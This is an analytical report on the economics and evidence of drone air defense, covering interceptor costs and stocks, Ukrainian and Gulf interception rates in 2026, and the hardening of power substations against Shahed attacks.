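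Wes Rumbaugh made a similar case in CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* (2024), about American ships that used $2 million missiles against Houthi drones reported to cost $2,000. Cheaper weapons have a shorter range, so they can protect the ship that carries them but not the merchant vessels around it. They also leave less room for error. The USS *Gravely*, a $2 billion destroyer, used its gun to shoot down an anti-ship missile that had come within a mile of it.

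The argument also applies to drones. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) cites the January 2024 attack on Tower 22, a base in Jordan, where a single one-way attack drone killed three American soldiers. In a Reuters report carried by the Arizona Daily Star, Borys, a Ukrainian interceptor commander, said that using 50 interceptors on one Shahed would be "worth it" because the Shahed could destroy something far more valuable. Fifty interceptors would cost $150,000 to $250,000, about four to seven times the price of the Shahed, but Borys is right if the target is a large transformer or an occupied apartment block.

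But the loss prevented shows only that a site is worth defending, not which weapon to use. Suppose a drone has a 50 percent chance of hitting a substation and would do $20 million of damage, for an expected loss of $10 million. A Patriot missile that works 90 percent of the time prevents $9 million of that loss for $3 million, a good bargain by Mitchell's test. Yet three interceptor drones, each with a 60 percent chance of success, would stop the attack 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.4³) for at most $15,000. The Patriot is worth its price only if the cheaper defense isn't available or can't stop the drone.

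The calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent, but fog that hides a Shahed from one pilot will probably hide it from the next. Crews also have only a few minutes before the drone leaves their range, so Borys would be unlikely to get 50 attempts. If a drone is already closing on a hospital, a commander with one Patriot battery should fire at it.

In a country at peace, the chance of an attack matters more than the price of the interceptor. For example, a system might cost $500,000 a year and stop half of the attacks on a site where a hit does $20 million of damage. It would pay for itself only if the site could expect at least one attack every 20 years, because $500,000 ÷ (0.5 × $20 million) = 5 percent a year. Officials rarely know the chance of an attack that precisely, but they can usually say whether 5 percent sounds far too high. It does for most town halls, but it may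 be too low for a major port within reach of a hostile militia.

### When stocks decide the matter

Mitchell's comparison holds for a single shot. It fails when defenders fire interceptors faster than factories can replace them, because each missile used on a drone is then unavailable for a later, more dangerous attack.

FPRI estimates that American and allied forces fired at least 1,700 Patriot missiles in five weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. In the first four days they used about 225 a day, while the factory made 1.7 a day. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the United States alone used between 1,060 and 1,430 of the 2,330 PAC-3 MSE missiles it had before the war. By the summer, American stocks of Patriot missiles had fallen below 1,000, Park reports in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. In July the New York Times reported that President Trump had shelved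 plans to escalate, partly because interceptors were running low (cited in Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning*, 2026).

More money doesn't solve this quickly. Army Times (2026) reports a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for PAC-3 MSE missiles through fiscal 2032. But in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, Cancian and Park don't expect missiles from the large order in the fiscal 2027 budget to start arriving until May 2029.

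By Bloomberg's count, Iran had fired about 1,200 ballistic missiles and up to 4,000 drones at the region. Firing two Patriot missiles at each of 4,000 drones would have used 8,000, nearly 13 years of production at the 2025 rate of 620 a year. Making that many would take four years even at 2,000 a year, the rate the manufacturer hopes to reach by 2030. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense institute, calls the exchange "strategically ruinous" for this reason.

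Mitchell's own reasoning supports the same conclusion. If a Patriot missile can't be replaced for now, the loss from firing it at a drone is the damage done by a ballistic missile it can no longer stop, rather than its $4 million price. He also wants more cheap interceptors, so that the expensive ones last longer, but he opposes paying for them by cutting the expensive ones. Nothing in the stock figures supports such a cut.

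A local official can make the same check without knowing any prices. A port with 40 interceptor drones and a 60 percent success rate can expect to stop about 24 attackers before it runs out. If a hostile state could send 50 drones in one night, the port needs a larger stock, a faster supplier or a neighbor willing to lend interceptors, even if its cost-exchange ratio is favorable.

### Costs that simple ratios leave out

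**Radars and crews.** An interceptor is useless until someone knows where to send it. "We just need better radar," a Ukrainian drone commander told Military Times, in an interview that C4ISRNET also carried. The defender also pays for radars and crews on nights when nothing comes. Adding them gives

full cost per kill = (yearly cost of radars and crews ÷ drones stopped in a year) + (interceptor price ÷ success rate).

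Radars and crews that cost $1 million a year add $1,000 to the cost of each kill if they stop 1,000 drones in that year, but $100,000 if they stop ten. At ten kills, it hardly matters whether the interceptor costs $3,000 or $5,000. Cost ratios from Ukraine, where crews have targets almost every night, are therefore far too favorable to apply to a site that might see one attack in a decade. Money also can't always buy crews at short notice. In January 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making about 1,000 interceptors a day but lacked pilots, according to the Kharkiv outlet Gwara Media.

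A specialist at a Ukrainian military charity told Reuters that the first interceptor model to destroy a Shahed, in early 2025, became ineffective after four months because Russia made the Shahed faster. A buyer who spreads the cost of a system over ten years may therefore greatly underestimate its cost per year of useful life.

A drone shot down over a city still falls on it, sometimes with its warhead intact. Air forces count this as an interception even if the drone lands on a house. The defender's costs should include damage from falling debris, which is one reason to prefer stopping drones over open country.

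**Nights in shelters.** CSIS describes sirens waking millions of Ukrainians each night. If an alert deprives a million people of an hour of sleep, and they value that hour at only $3 each, the night has cost $3 million, about as much as a Patriot missile, even if every drone is shot down. People eventually stop going to shelters and accept more danger. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* reports that few civilians now respond to alerts for Shahed swarms.

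The attacker's side of the calculation is also incomplete. The price of a Shahed leaves out launch crews and fuel, which makes the attack look cheaper than it is. It also leaves out how the drones help Russia's missiles get through. Anokhin thinks the drones' more important role in large combined attacks is to exhaust air defenses ahead of the missiles, so a Shahed that hits nothing may still have helped a missile hit a power station.

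### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to compare one side's purchase price with the other's production cost. Iran charged Russia about $193,000 for a Shahed that may cost $35,000 to build. Dividing the price of a Patriot interceptor by the first figure gives a ratio of 16, and dividing it by the second gives 86. An official should check that each figure is what that side paid. Export controls can also raise the attacker's figure by making parts more expensive.

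Percentages in sales material are useful for calculating costs only if it is clear what they measure. Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* reports a test with "90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions," in which pilots made only minor corrections. This figure seems to describe how much of the work the software did, not how often the interceptors hit their targets. Dividing $3,500 by 0.9 to get a cost per kill would therefore be wrong unless the maker can show how many interceptors missed.

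Another mistake is to credit the defense with every drone that failed. CSIS's 90 percent includes drones that failed for other reasons, such as a crash. If 20 out of 100 drones would have failed anyway and 10 hit their targets, the defense stopped 70, not 90, so its cost per kill is almost 30 percent higher than it first appears. A vendor who reports only the share of drones that "did not reach the target" may be making this mistake.

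The right figure for the loss prevented is the likely damage from one hit, including injuries and the weeks without power or port traffic. Advocates of expensive defenses tend to count the whole value of the site instead. Mitchell mentions a $13 billion aircraft carrier, but a Shahed's 50-kilogram warhead would damage a carrier without sinking it. If a proposal's loss figure equals the cost of replacing the entire facility, it is almost certainly too high.

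Old figures can make a calculation wrong even if each was accurate at the time. Combining a drone price from 2022 with an interception rate from late 2026 mixes conditions that never existed together. The remedy is to write the date beside every figure, then redo the calculation with the least favorable value from each range. If the decision changes, the official should find out more about the figure that changed it before signing a contract.

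## Shooting drones down: evidence from Ukraine and the Gulf

Ukraine stopped four out of five Russian drones at the start of 2026 and about 19 out of 20 in the spring, but the share fell in the summer when Russia switched to jet-powered drones. American and Arab forces in the Gulf had excellent missiles but very few cheap weapons to use against drones of the same Iranian design. These campaigns are the best evidence so far on how many drones a defense can stop and how much of that success a city could reproduce.

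### From detection to kill

An interception begins when a sensor picks up the drone. Microphones are the cheapest kind. A Shahed's piston engine is loud, and software can recognize the sound and work out the drone's position and course from the times at which the sound reached several microphones. In 2024 General James Hecker, then commander of US air forces in Europe, said Ukraine had almost 10,000 such sensors at $400 to $500 each. The network therefore cost less than two Patriot missiles. But sound takes about nine seconds to travel three kilometers, and in that time a drone at 600 km/h flies another kilometer and a half.

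Radar measures distance directly and works in the dark. But hills, buildings and the curve of the earth hide low-flying aircraft from it, so a region needs many radars. Cameras, with thermal imaging at night, show what the object is and let a gunner or pilot aim in the final stage of an interception.

Computers combine these reports into one map, which soldiers call the air picture. According to Air Force Times, the most common interceptions in Ukraine start this way, with radar tracks and acoustic reports that reach the pilot through a military system called Mission Control. *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes a night with a machine-gun crew outside Kyiv. The commander watched a tablet connected to a central radar system. A circle marked the airspace his crew had to protect,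 and a red marker showed an approaching drone.

Those sector boundaries largely determine which crew fires. Commanders try to use the cheapest weapon that can reach the drone in time and save missiles for targets that nothing else can stop. When a drone crosses into another sector, some crews can now pass the target to the crew there.

To use an interceptor drone, the pilot flies it toward the target's radar position until the target appears on the camera, then rams it or sets off a charge beside it. In early 2026 pilots still did most of this by hand. Phoenix, who commands drone operations in a National Guard formation called Lazar's Group, told Air Force Times that AI features are nice "but sometimes they just aren't working." A good crew can be very effective flying by hand. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* describes two people who shot down 23 Shaheds in one engagement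 in March, a record for the Ukrainian forces.

### The weapons compared

| Weapon | Price per shot | Reach | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guns, including automated turrets | A few dollars a round | 1–2 km | Jets are too fast and often too high | Regular use |
| Jamming and false satellite signals | Almost nothing | A few km to tens of km | Little effect on drones that navigate by camera | Regular use |
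| Interceptor drones | $2,300–5,000 | Up to about 25 km | Most are slower than a jet | Regular use against propeller drones, early combat use against jets |
| Fighters and helicopters | From cannon shells to missiles at about $1 million | Hundreds of km | Few aircraft, too few missiles | Regular use |
| Ground-launched guided missiles | About $1 million (NASAMS) to over $3 million (Patriot) | Tens of km | Price and small stocks | Regular use |
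| Lasers | A few dollars of electricity | A few km | One target at a time; fog, rain and smoke | Fielded in Israel, mostly trials elsewhere |
| Microwave weapons | A few dollars of electricity or less | About 1 km | Short reach, and they can upset other electronics | Trials and small deployments |

The first five rows of the table show the defenses Ukraine uses. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists fighter and army aviation, surface-to-air missile units, mobile gun teams, drone operators and electronic warfare. It doesn't mention lasers or microwaves.

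Jamming is more useful alongside interceptors than alone, because it can help crews catch drones that it doesn't bring down itself. The Associated Press reports that Ukraine uses electronic warfare to push incoming drones into narrow corridors, where interceptor crews have a better chance of catching them.

Lasers have the best record of the two newer weapons. Israel's Defense Ministry said in May 2025 that its forces had shot down dozens of drones with a laser during the war with Hezbollah, and it delivered the first operational Iron Beam, a more powerful system, that December. Britain has tested a naval laser called DragonFire at a stated cost of about £10 a shot. Each shot is cheap, but a laser has to stay on one drone until it burns through. A laser that reached 3 kilometers and needed five seconds per target could stop 12 Shaheds flying straight toward it in a stream, but only three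 jet-powered drones at 600 km/h.

A microwave weapon can disable many drones with one pulse. In an August 2025 demonstration, the American company Epirus brought down all 61 drones, 49 of them at once, but these were small drones at short range on a test site. A city has no reason to buy a microwave weapon until its army has operated one through a winter.

### The interceptors' good spring

Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports that Ukraine stopped 80.2 percent of Russian drones in December 2025 and 90 percent in March. The Defense Ministry credited new systems and improvements to older ones. Interceptor drones were the fastest-growing part of the defense. Ukraine made 100,000 of them in 2025, and Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, report that interceptor flights rose by nearly 55 percent from February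 to March. Crews flew about 6,300 flights in February, which implies close to 9,800 in March.

Ukraine's commander-in-chief at the time credited interceptors with over 70 percent of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv and its region in February. Some accounts wrongly apply this figure to the whole country. Just Security specifies that it covers Kyiv and its region, while Air Force Times gives it for the capital and puts the national share at one in three aerial targets. A rough estimate supports the lower national share. Interceptors destroyed about 1,500 drones that month. If Russia launched roughly as many as the 5,131 it sent in December, and Ukraine stopped 85 percent, it brought down about 4,400, and interceptors accounted for 34 percent of them.

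Radar and trained pilots were scarcer than interceptors. Air Force Times reports that units received more than 1,500 interceptors a day in December and January. That is about 46,000 a month, or seven for every flight in February. Some of these went into stocks and training, but crews clearly weren't held back by a shortage of interceptors.

Russia's propeller drone launches peaked in May at nearly 7,500, according to a count by Kyle Glen of the Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, cited in Rushton (2026), *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. Rushton says interception rates peaked at around 95 percent. If that rate held all month, about 375 drones got through, compared with about 1,000 in December, even though Russia launched almost 50 percent more drones in May.

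### The jets

Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. Harasym and colleagues put their number at about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August* reports the further rise to 2,800 and cites an Air Force spokesman's estimate that Ukraine was stopping around 60 percent of them.

| Period (2026) | Jet drones launched | Jets stopped | Other drones stopped |
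|---|---|---|---|
| August | About 2,800 | About 60% | Up to 95% |
| September 1–26 | Over 2,730 | 55% | Not given |
| October | About 3,900 | 66% | 89% |
| November 22–28 | 1,126 | 77% | 91% |
| Commander's statement, December 6 | Not given | At least 80% | 95–100% |

The September figures come from Zelensky, in UNN's *Зеленский заявил, что сейчас уровень перехвата реактивных "шахедов" составляет 55%*, and count drones that Ukraine shot down or jammed. For October, Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* gives separate rates for jet and ordinary Shaheds, and totals of 6,473 launches and 4,859 kills. Together these imply about 3,900 jets and 2,600 ordinary Shaheds. For the November week, h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) reports 871 jets shot down out of 1,126.

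Ukraine's interception rate for Russian jet drones was higher on some single days than over the surrounding months. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* reports that Ukraine stopped 146 of 174 in 12 hours of daylight on September 30. The rate was over 83 percent on October 1, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's air defense intercepts over 83% of Russian jet drones*, and over 82 percent on October 7, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepts record 82% of Russian jet drones in latest attacks*. The rate for all of October was 66 percent. An official who had planned around the 84 percent record would have expected about half as many hits as there were that month.

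The interception rate for jets recovered, but people on the ground will have felt less improvement than the percentages suggest. The rate rose by 22 points, while the number of jets getting through fell by only a quarter, because Russia kept launching more. About 47 a day got through in September, 43 in October and 36 in the last full week of November. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 jets were not shot down in that November week, compared with roughly 70 drones of other kinds.

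Gun crews are the first to struggle as drones get faster. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian Air Force reserve officer who runs an air defense company, told reporters that crews used to have about a minute to detect and engage a Shahed and now have about six seconds for a jet-powered drone. The jet flies a little over three times as fast, which alone would leave crews about 18 seconds. A fixed delay for finding the target and aiming would explain the shorter time. For example, if a Shahed is in view for 77 seconds and a jet for 23, a 17-second delay leaves 60 and 6 seconds.

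If that's roughly right, reacting faster helps much more against jets than using a bigger gun. A turret that aims itself in five seconds would have 18 seconds left to fire, three times as long as the crew has. UNITED24 Media's *Kyiv Rolls Out 12+ .50-Cal Turrets to Hunt Russia’s Jet-Powered Drones* reports that Kyiv has installed such turrets. They still can't reach drones that fly too high, a problem that the crew visited by the Associated Press complained about.

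An interceptor drone flying at 300 km/h can catch a Shahed flying at 180 km/h from behind, often with time for a second attempt. It can't catch a jet-powered drone flying at 500 km/h, so it gets only one pass, from the front, as the two approach each other at a combined 800 km/h.

The crew must also be closer to the target to stop a jet-powered drone. Suppose radar detects the drone 30 kilometers from its target and the crew takes a minute to launch. An interceptor flying at 350 km/h can cover about 15 kilometers before the jet arrives. Against a slower Shahed, it has time to fly its full range of 25 kilometers. Covering the same area against jets therefore takes almost three times as many crews, even if each interceptor works perfectly.

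Ukraine has combined several weapons because no single one stops Russia's jet drones (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour*). Ukrainian companies had the first purpose-built interceptors in combat by late September. Manufacturers told the Associated Press that building enough of them and training the pilots could take up to six months.

Fighter aircraft currently make the largest single contribution. Fenbert reports that Drapatyi, the commander-in-chief, said F-16s account for 40 percent of the jet-powered drones shot down, and that both the F-16s and Ukraine's MiGs are short of air-to-air missiles. At an interception rate of 80 percent, F-16s would be stopping 32 percent of all jet-powered drones. If they were unavailable and no other weapon caught the drones they now shoot down, Ukraine would be stopping 48 percent.

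The contest between drones and defenses isn't settled. Mukhina's title refers to the next generation of Russian drones. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Zelensky cited Russian documents with plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

### The price of stopping a jet

Nobody has published a full set of figures for the cost of shooting down a jet drone. The table uses known prices where they exist and marks the assumptions. For comparison, a jet drone at three times the price of a $35,000 Shahed would cost $105,000.

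| Means | Cost per jet destroyed | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine gun or turret | About $4,000 in ammunition | 1,000 rounds per kill at $4 each; crew and turret not included |
| Existing interceptor drone | About $50,000 | $5,000 each, one success in ten |
| New, faster interceptor drone | About $45,000 | $15,000 each, one success in three |
| F-16 with laser-guided rockets | About $60,000–100,000 | One or two rockets at about $35,000, plus an hour's flying |
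| F-16 with a long-range missile | Over $1 million | One missile per kill |
| NASAMS | Over $1 million | One missile per kill |
| Patriot | Over $3 million, or $6 million if the crew fires two | Every target destroyed |

The success rates for interceptors are guesses, and buyers should insist on better estimates before buying. But the cost gap between the rows is so wide that the guesses hardly affect the conclusion. A faster interceptor that cost $15,000 and missed six times out of seven would cost about as much per drone destroyed as the drone itself. A missile that never missed would cost ten to thirty times as much as its target.

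The missile rows also explain Drapatyi's shortage. The official list for October has 2,688 jet kills. If F-16s made 40 percent of them with one long-range missile each, the missiles alone cost over a billion dollars that month. Pilots must be using cheaper rockets or guns for many of these kills, because otherwise the missile stock would already be gone.

Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, seems right that the jets get past the cheap weapons that had let Ukraine save its missiles for other targets, but don't defeat the missile defense itself. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine now has to use scarce Patriots on the jets. Ukraine can't spare them, because no cheap weapon can intercept ballistic and hypersonic missiles. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* reports that Ukraine intercepted 26 such missiles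 from September to November.

### The Gulf in 2026

The Gulf states entered the war with the opposite mix of defenses. Just Security reports that when Iran launched hundreds of Shaheds at them in March 2026, their American-made systems worked as designed, but interceptor stocks drained quickly because the systems weren't built for attacks on that scale.

American and allied forces fired about 49 Patriot missiles a day over five weeks. Ukraine used about 700 of the most advanced Patriots in four winter months, or about six a day, while Russia was launching more than 5,000 drones a month at Ukraine. This comparison slightly overstates Ukraine's efficiency, because Ukraine had fewer missiles to fire and let more ballistic missiles through.

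Drones were only partly to blame for the Gulf's Patriot shortage. Firing two Patriots at each of Iran's roughly 1,200 ballistic missiles would have used 2,400, more than the estimated 1,700 fired. The Patriots wasted on drones added to that demand. Cheap interceptors couldn't have stopped the ballistic missiles, but they could have freed Patriot crews from dealing with Shaheds.

A high interception rate would not have been enough either. If Iran launched 4,000 drones, the top of the estimate, and defenders had stopped 95 percent, Ukraine's best rate, 200 would still have arrived. Rushton reports that Iranian drones got through sophisticated American defenses and caused billions of dollars' worth of damage. A few hits are enough to cause that much damage when the targets are radars, aircraft and fuel stores. A military base in the Gulf has more value in one place than almost anything a Shahed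 could hit in a Ukrainian town, so the same interception rate leaves a much larger loss.

The Americans and the Gulf governments then turned to Ukraine for help. Ukrainian interceptors and specialists came to help protect American bases, according to Rushton. Just Security reports that Ukraine has agreed to supply Gulf states with a complete package of interception technology, electronic warfare and naval drones, and offers partners the designs and methods to build and modify the equipment themselves.

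The interceptors Ukraine is known for were built to stop propeller drones, and Iran showed a jet version of the Shahed in 2023. A Gulf government that stockpiles 10,000 of the spring 2026 interceptors could end up in the same position as Ukraine in August.

### How far to trust the counts

Ukraine publishes both the number of drones launched at it and the number it shoots down, so outsiders can calculate an interception rate and compare it with the damage. Russia's Defense Ministry publishes only the number shot down, which was 15,848 in November according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), so outsiders can't calculate a rate from its figures. The Ukrainian figures also have flaws.

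Ukraine's monthly interception totals are hard to compare because the categories change. Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) reports 4,700 targets, and the ministry's announcement for October reports 8,000, 70 percent more. The October list counts decoys together with ordinary Shaheds, while the September list doesn't mention decoys. Shaheds of both kinds rose 4 percent, from 4,657 to 4,859. Subtracting the General Staff's figures from the ministry's suggests that about 2,300 of the October kills were decoys.

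Officials also contradict one another. Prime Minister Serhii Koretskyi put the August total at about 530 jet-powered drones and forecast a twelvefold increase for November (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). But the Air Force spokesman had said that Russia launched around 800 in four days of late August, so 530 can't be right for the month, and the forecast increase was a little over twofold. The forecast was also too high, since at the pace of November 22–28 Russia would launch about 4,800 in a month.

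Drapatyi's figure of 95 to 100 percent for ordinary Shaheds is also slightly higher than the 91 percent his General Staff counted a week earlier.

Credit for kills is even less reliable than the totals. In mid-October the Defense Ministry said that private air defense teams had shot down more than 60 targets with all their weapons. Two weeks later it gave the same figure for the teams' turrets alone, as Vivdych (2026) notes in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*. Units have a motive to claim kills, since Ukraine gives them reward points and now offers five times as many for a jet. Official channels said the Russian drone caused the explosion that Associated Press reporters saw from the gun crew's position, but witnesses at the site said a Ukrainian air defense rocket caused it.

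Adding up the official reports doesn't solve this problem. Owl Insight, a pseudonymous analyst, added them up carefully and found that 2,062 of 2,809 jets were shot down in November, or 73 percent. The tally covers night attacks, which would explain why it includes far fewer jets than the General Staff's weekly figures imply. It also lists at least 159 missiles launched and at least 194 shot down, which is impossible unless many launches went unrecorded.

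Some checks support Ukraine's interception figures. In December 2025 Ukraine reported that about 1,000 drones had got past its defenses, and Anokhin's separate analysis found 886 hits. The remaining hundred or so could easily have crashed or missed. Both figures rest on Ukrainian official data, so their agreement is better evidence that the data are consistent than that they are true. Still, an air force that invented its kills would struggle to keep its claims consistent with the damage for long.

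Planners can use monthly interception rates to see trends and to see that jet-powered drones are much harder to stop than propeller drones. But a difference of five percentage points between two weapons' reported rates is too small to justify choosing one over the other. A sensible official would take the monthly rate for the relevant type of drone, subtract five to ten percentage points, and ignore record days.

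Even an accurate interception rate for Shahed drones doesn't measure how safe civilians are, because it leaves out missiles, glide bombs and short-range drones. The United Nations found that the war killed 95 percent more civilians in October 2026 than in October 2025, Fenbert reports. Those other weapons account for part of the increase.

### How distributed is Ukraine's defense?

Drone production in Ukraine is spread across more than 500 companies, according to Just Security, and 40 to 50 of them lead the market. The state does not favor any one company when it buys. Units can order interceptors directly from manufacturers through an online marketplace, and engineers change the design within weeks of hearing from crews. Lazar's Group builds its own models, with radio links that are harder to jam.

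Companies have also begun to defend themselves. By June, Ukraine had authorized 30 to form air defense units (Savić 2026, *Ukraine’s ‘Private Air Shield’ Expands as 30 Companies Get Defense Ministry Go-Ahead*). By October, nearly 100 had joined (Mukhina 2026, *To scale up air defense without straining the front, Ukraine enlists business*). One of them, the delivery company Nova Poshta, has shot down Shaheds (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Delivery Giant Built Its Own Air Defense*). Since November, corporate teams have been allowed to protect other firms, arm their interceptors with warheads and fly manned aircraft (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine Expands Private Air Defense to Manned Aircraft and Warhead-Equipped Interceptor Drones*).

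The private teams' contribution is still tiny. They have shot down sixty-odd drones in under a year, fewer than one per company, while Ukraine's forces as a whole shot down about 4,900 Shaheds in October alone. The teams' crews fight under Air Force command, so they add local money and people to a national system but are not independent of it.

All these crews share the same air picture. Air Force Times reports that a Starlink cutoff in early 2026, which SpaceX had aimed at Russian users of the satellite internet service, also disconnected some Ukrainian units and left parts of the front unable to intercept anything. Hundreds of workshops and crews had depended on one foreign company's network. Ukrainian drone makers have a similar weakness, since almost 89 percent of them rely on Chinese components.

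The defense therefore relies on many weapon makers and crews, with shared detection and command. Vitalik Buterin's case for defenses that many people control fits the makers and crews well. They found a way to stop propeller-driven Shaheds faster and more cheaply than any missile program could have. The jet-powered drones are a harder test of his case. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate them, which suggests that small producers don't prepare for a new threat unless the main buyer asks them to. When the jets came, the state's F-16s shot down more of them than any other weapon did.

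### What a city could copy

A city without a wartime army can't field fighter jets or Patriot missiles, and most cities don't need them. Interceptor drones make sense for cities within reach of a state or militia that has one-way attack drones. They work poorly against one person flying a quadcopter from the next street, because the flight is over before a crew can launch an interceptor.

For a city that does face Shaheds, the detection network is the best first thing to copy. A ring 30 kilometers from the center is about 190 kilometers long. If each microphone can hear a Shahed from 3 kilometers away, 32 would cover the ring once, and 100 would allow for overlaps and breakdowns. At $500 each, 100 microphones would cost $50,000, before masts, data links and software. They would give ten minutes' warning of a Shahed and about three minutes' warning of a jet at 600 km/h. Even if the city never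 buys a weapon, people could use that time to reach shelter and operators could shut down equipment.

The warning also has to reach the army and neighboring towns, which is harder than buying microphones. Air Force Times reports that the European Union's plan for a "drone wall" along its eastern border has run into both political and technical trouble. A mayor has less influence over a defense ministry than Brussels does. Interceptors are close to useless without an agreement on who receives the data and who assigns targets, and such an agreement costs almost nothing.

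Interceptor crews come next, posted on the approaches rather than in the center. The staff will cost far more than the drones. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes about ten employees, so four posts need about 40. At $60,000 each, they would cost $2.4 million a year, while 100 interceptors at $5,000 each would cost $500,000. Reservists who report only when intelligence warns of an attack would be much cheaper, but they would be slower and less practiced, and Ukraine's best crews are good partly because they fly almost every night.

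A port or power company could pay for some of this, as Ukrainian firms do, if it works under military or police command. Even then, the law may not allow anyone to fire over a city in peacetime. Machine guns would be the hardest weapon to justify because their bullets fall back to the ground.

The city should buy any defense in small batches. Ukraine's interceptors were highly successful in May but only partly effective in August. A contract for 50 interceptors a year, with the right to switch to a newer model, is worth more than 500 delivered at once, as long as the supplier can send more within days if an attack comes.

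## Hardening sites so that a hit does less damage

Even good air defenses let some drones through, and how much each one destroys depends partly on what stands around its target.

Walls and nets physically block a drone, so they have to withstand the same weight, speed and explosive charge whether or not AI does the steering. But partial protection helps less against a drone that can recognize a transformer in its camera image, because it is more likely to find the one transformer without a cover, or the open side of a cover.

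### What each option can stop

| Option | Drones it suits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nets and light cages | FPV drones and quadcopters | A Shahed tears through them |
| Steel cable cages | Some propeller-driven one-way attack drones | Heavier or faster drones; access for firefighters |
| Gabions (wire cages filled with rock) and sandbags | Near misses by any drone | Usually open at the top |
| Concrete shells around equipment | Direct hits by one-way attack drones | Heavy missiles |
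| Shelters for people | All types, if a warning comes in time | Minutes of notice |
| Burial | One-way attack drones and some missiles | Very high cost, slow to build |
| Dispersal over several sites | One-way attack drones | More sites to staff and guard |
| Spare equipment and backup supply | Anything that destroys equipment | Doesn't protect people |

Nets work against FPV drones because the drones are light. The energy a barrier must absorb is ½*mv*², where *m* is the drone's mass and *v* its speed. A 200-kilogram Shahed at 180 km/h carries more than 100 times the energy of a 4-kilogram FPV drone at 120 km/h. A drone of the Shahed's weight flying at 600 km/h would carry 11 times the energy of the Shahed.

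Screens can also set off the warhead before it reaches the equipment. Engineers estimate the benefit with a scaled distance,

*Z* = *R* ÷ *W*^(1/3),

where *R* is the distance from the explosion and *W* the weight of explosive. Two explosions with the same *Z* produce roughly the same peak pressure. If a screen 5 meters from a tank is adequate against a 50-kilogram warhead, a 100-kilogram warhead calls for about 6.3 meters. The formula covers blast only. Fragments fly much farther, which is why sites with screens still need gabions.

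To protect people, a shelter's distance from them matters as much as the strength of its walls. Three minutes' warning of a jet drone gives a person time to walk about 250 meters.

### Ukraine's three tiers

After Russia's first mass attacks on the power grid in late 2022, the Ukrainian government ordered standard designs for protecting substations. *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by Business Censor, describes the three tiers of protection that followed and who paid for them. The second and third tiers were meant only for autotransformers, the large transformers that link lines of different voltages. A substation can cover dozens of hectares, and its autotransformers are the hardest parts to replace.

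| Tier | Construction | Intended to stop | Approximate cost | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sandbags and gabions | Fragments and debris | Low | Complete at priority sites in 2026 |
| 2 | Reinforced concrete around each transformer | Direct drone hits | $1.6–2.8 million per transformer from one builder, $5.8 million and up from the other | 74 transformers inside shelters by October 2025 |
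| 3 | Large permanent structures | Direct hits by single missiles | About $104 million per contract | None finished; 10–56% built when work stopped |

(Dollar figures assume 43 hryvnias to the dollar.)

The two builders were Ukrenergo, the state grid operator, and the government's Restoration Agency. A parliamentary commission found that Ukrenergo paid roughly market prices and the agency three to four times as much. According to Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*, the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, told parliament that a second-tier shelter costs less than one $3 million Patriot missile. His claim is true at Ukrenergo's prices but not at the agency's.

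The shelters have held up well. In Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025), the energy analyst Oleksandr Kharchenko says that one of 74 protected transformers was lost, to a direct hit by a heavy missile. But some of the 74 were in shelters that were never hit. The Restoration Agency says its shelters withstood strikes at more than 14 substations. If Russia hit one shelter at each substation, the loss rate was closer to one in 15. That is still a good result, and the second tier wasn't built to stop the kind of missile that destroyed the one transformer.

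Shmyhal said in January 2026 that some shelters had survived as many as 20 Shahed hits (RBC-Ukraine, *Concrete sarcophagi protect transformers even after 20 Shahed hits*, 2026). The claim comes from the government that paid for the shelters, but the parliamentary commission that harshly criticized the spending also recorded only one breach. The International Energy Agency's *Energy System Resilience* reports that, in tests, the first two tiers cut damage from near misses by about half.

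The third tier was a costly mistake. By the Restoration Agency's own figures, at least 16 billion of the 27.8 billion hryvnias it spent from 2023 to 2025 (about $370 million) went on third-tier shelters that were never finished. Foreign partners declined to pay for an untested design at that price. In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine’s energy vulnerability*, Kharchenko says that third-tier protection for a substation costs three or four times as much as the equipment inside, and recommends buying spare equipment instead.

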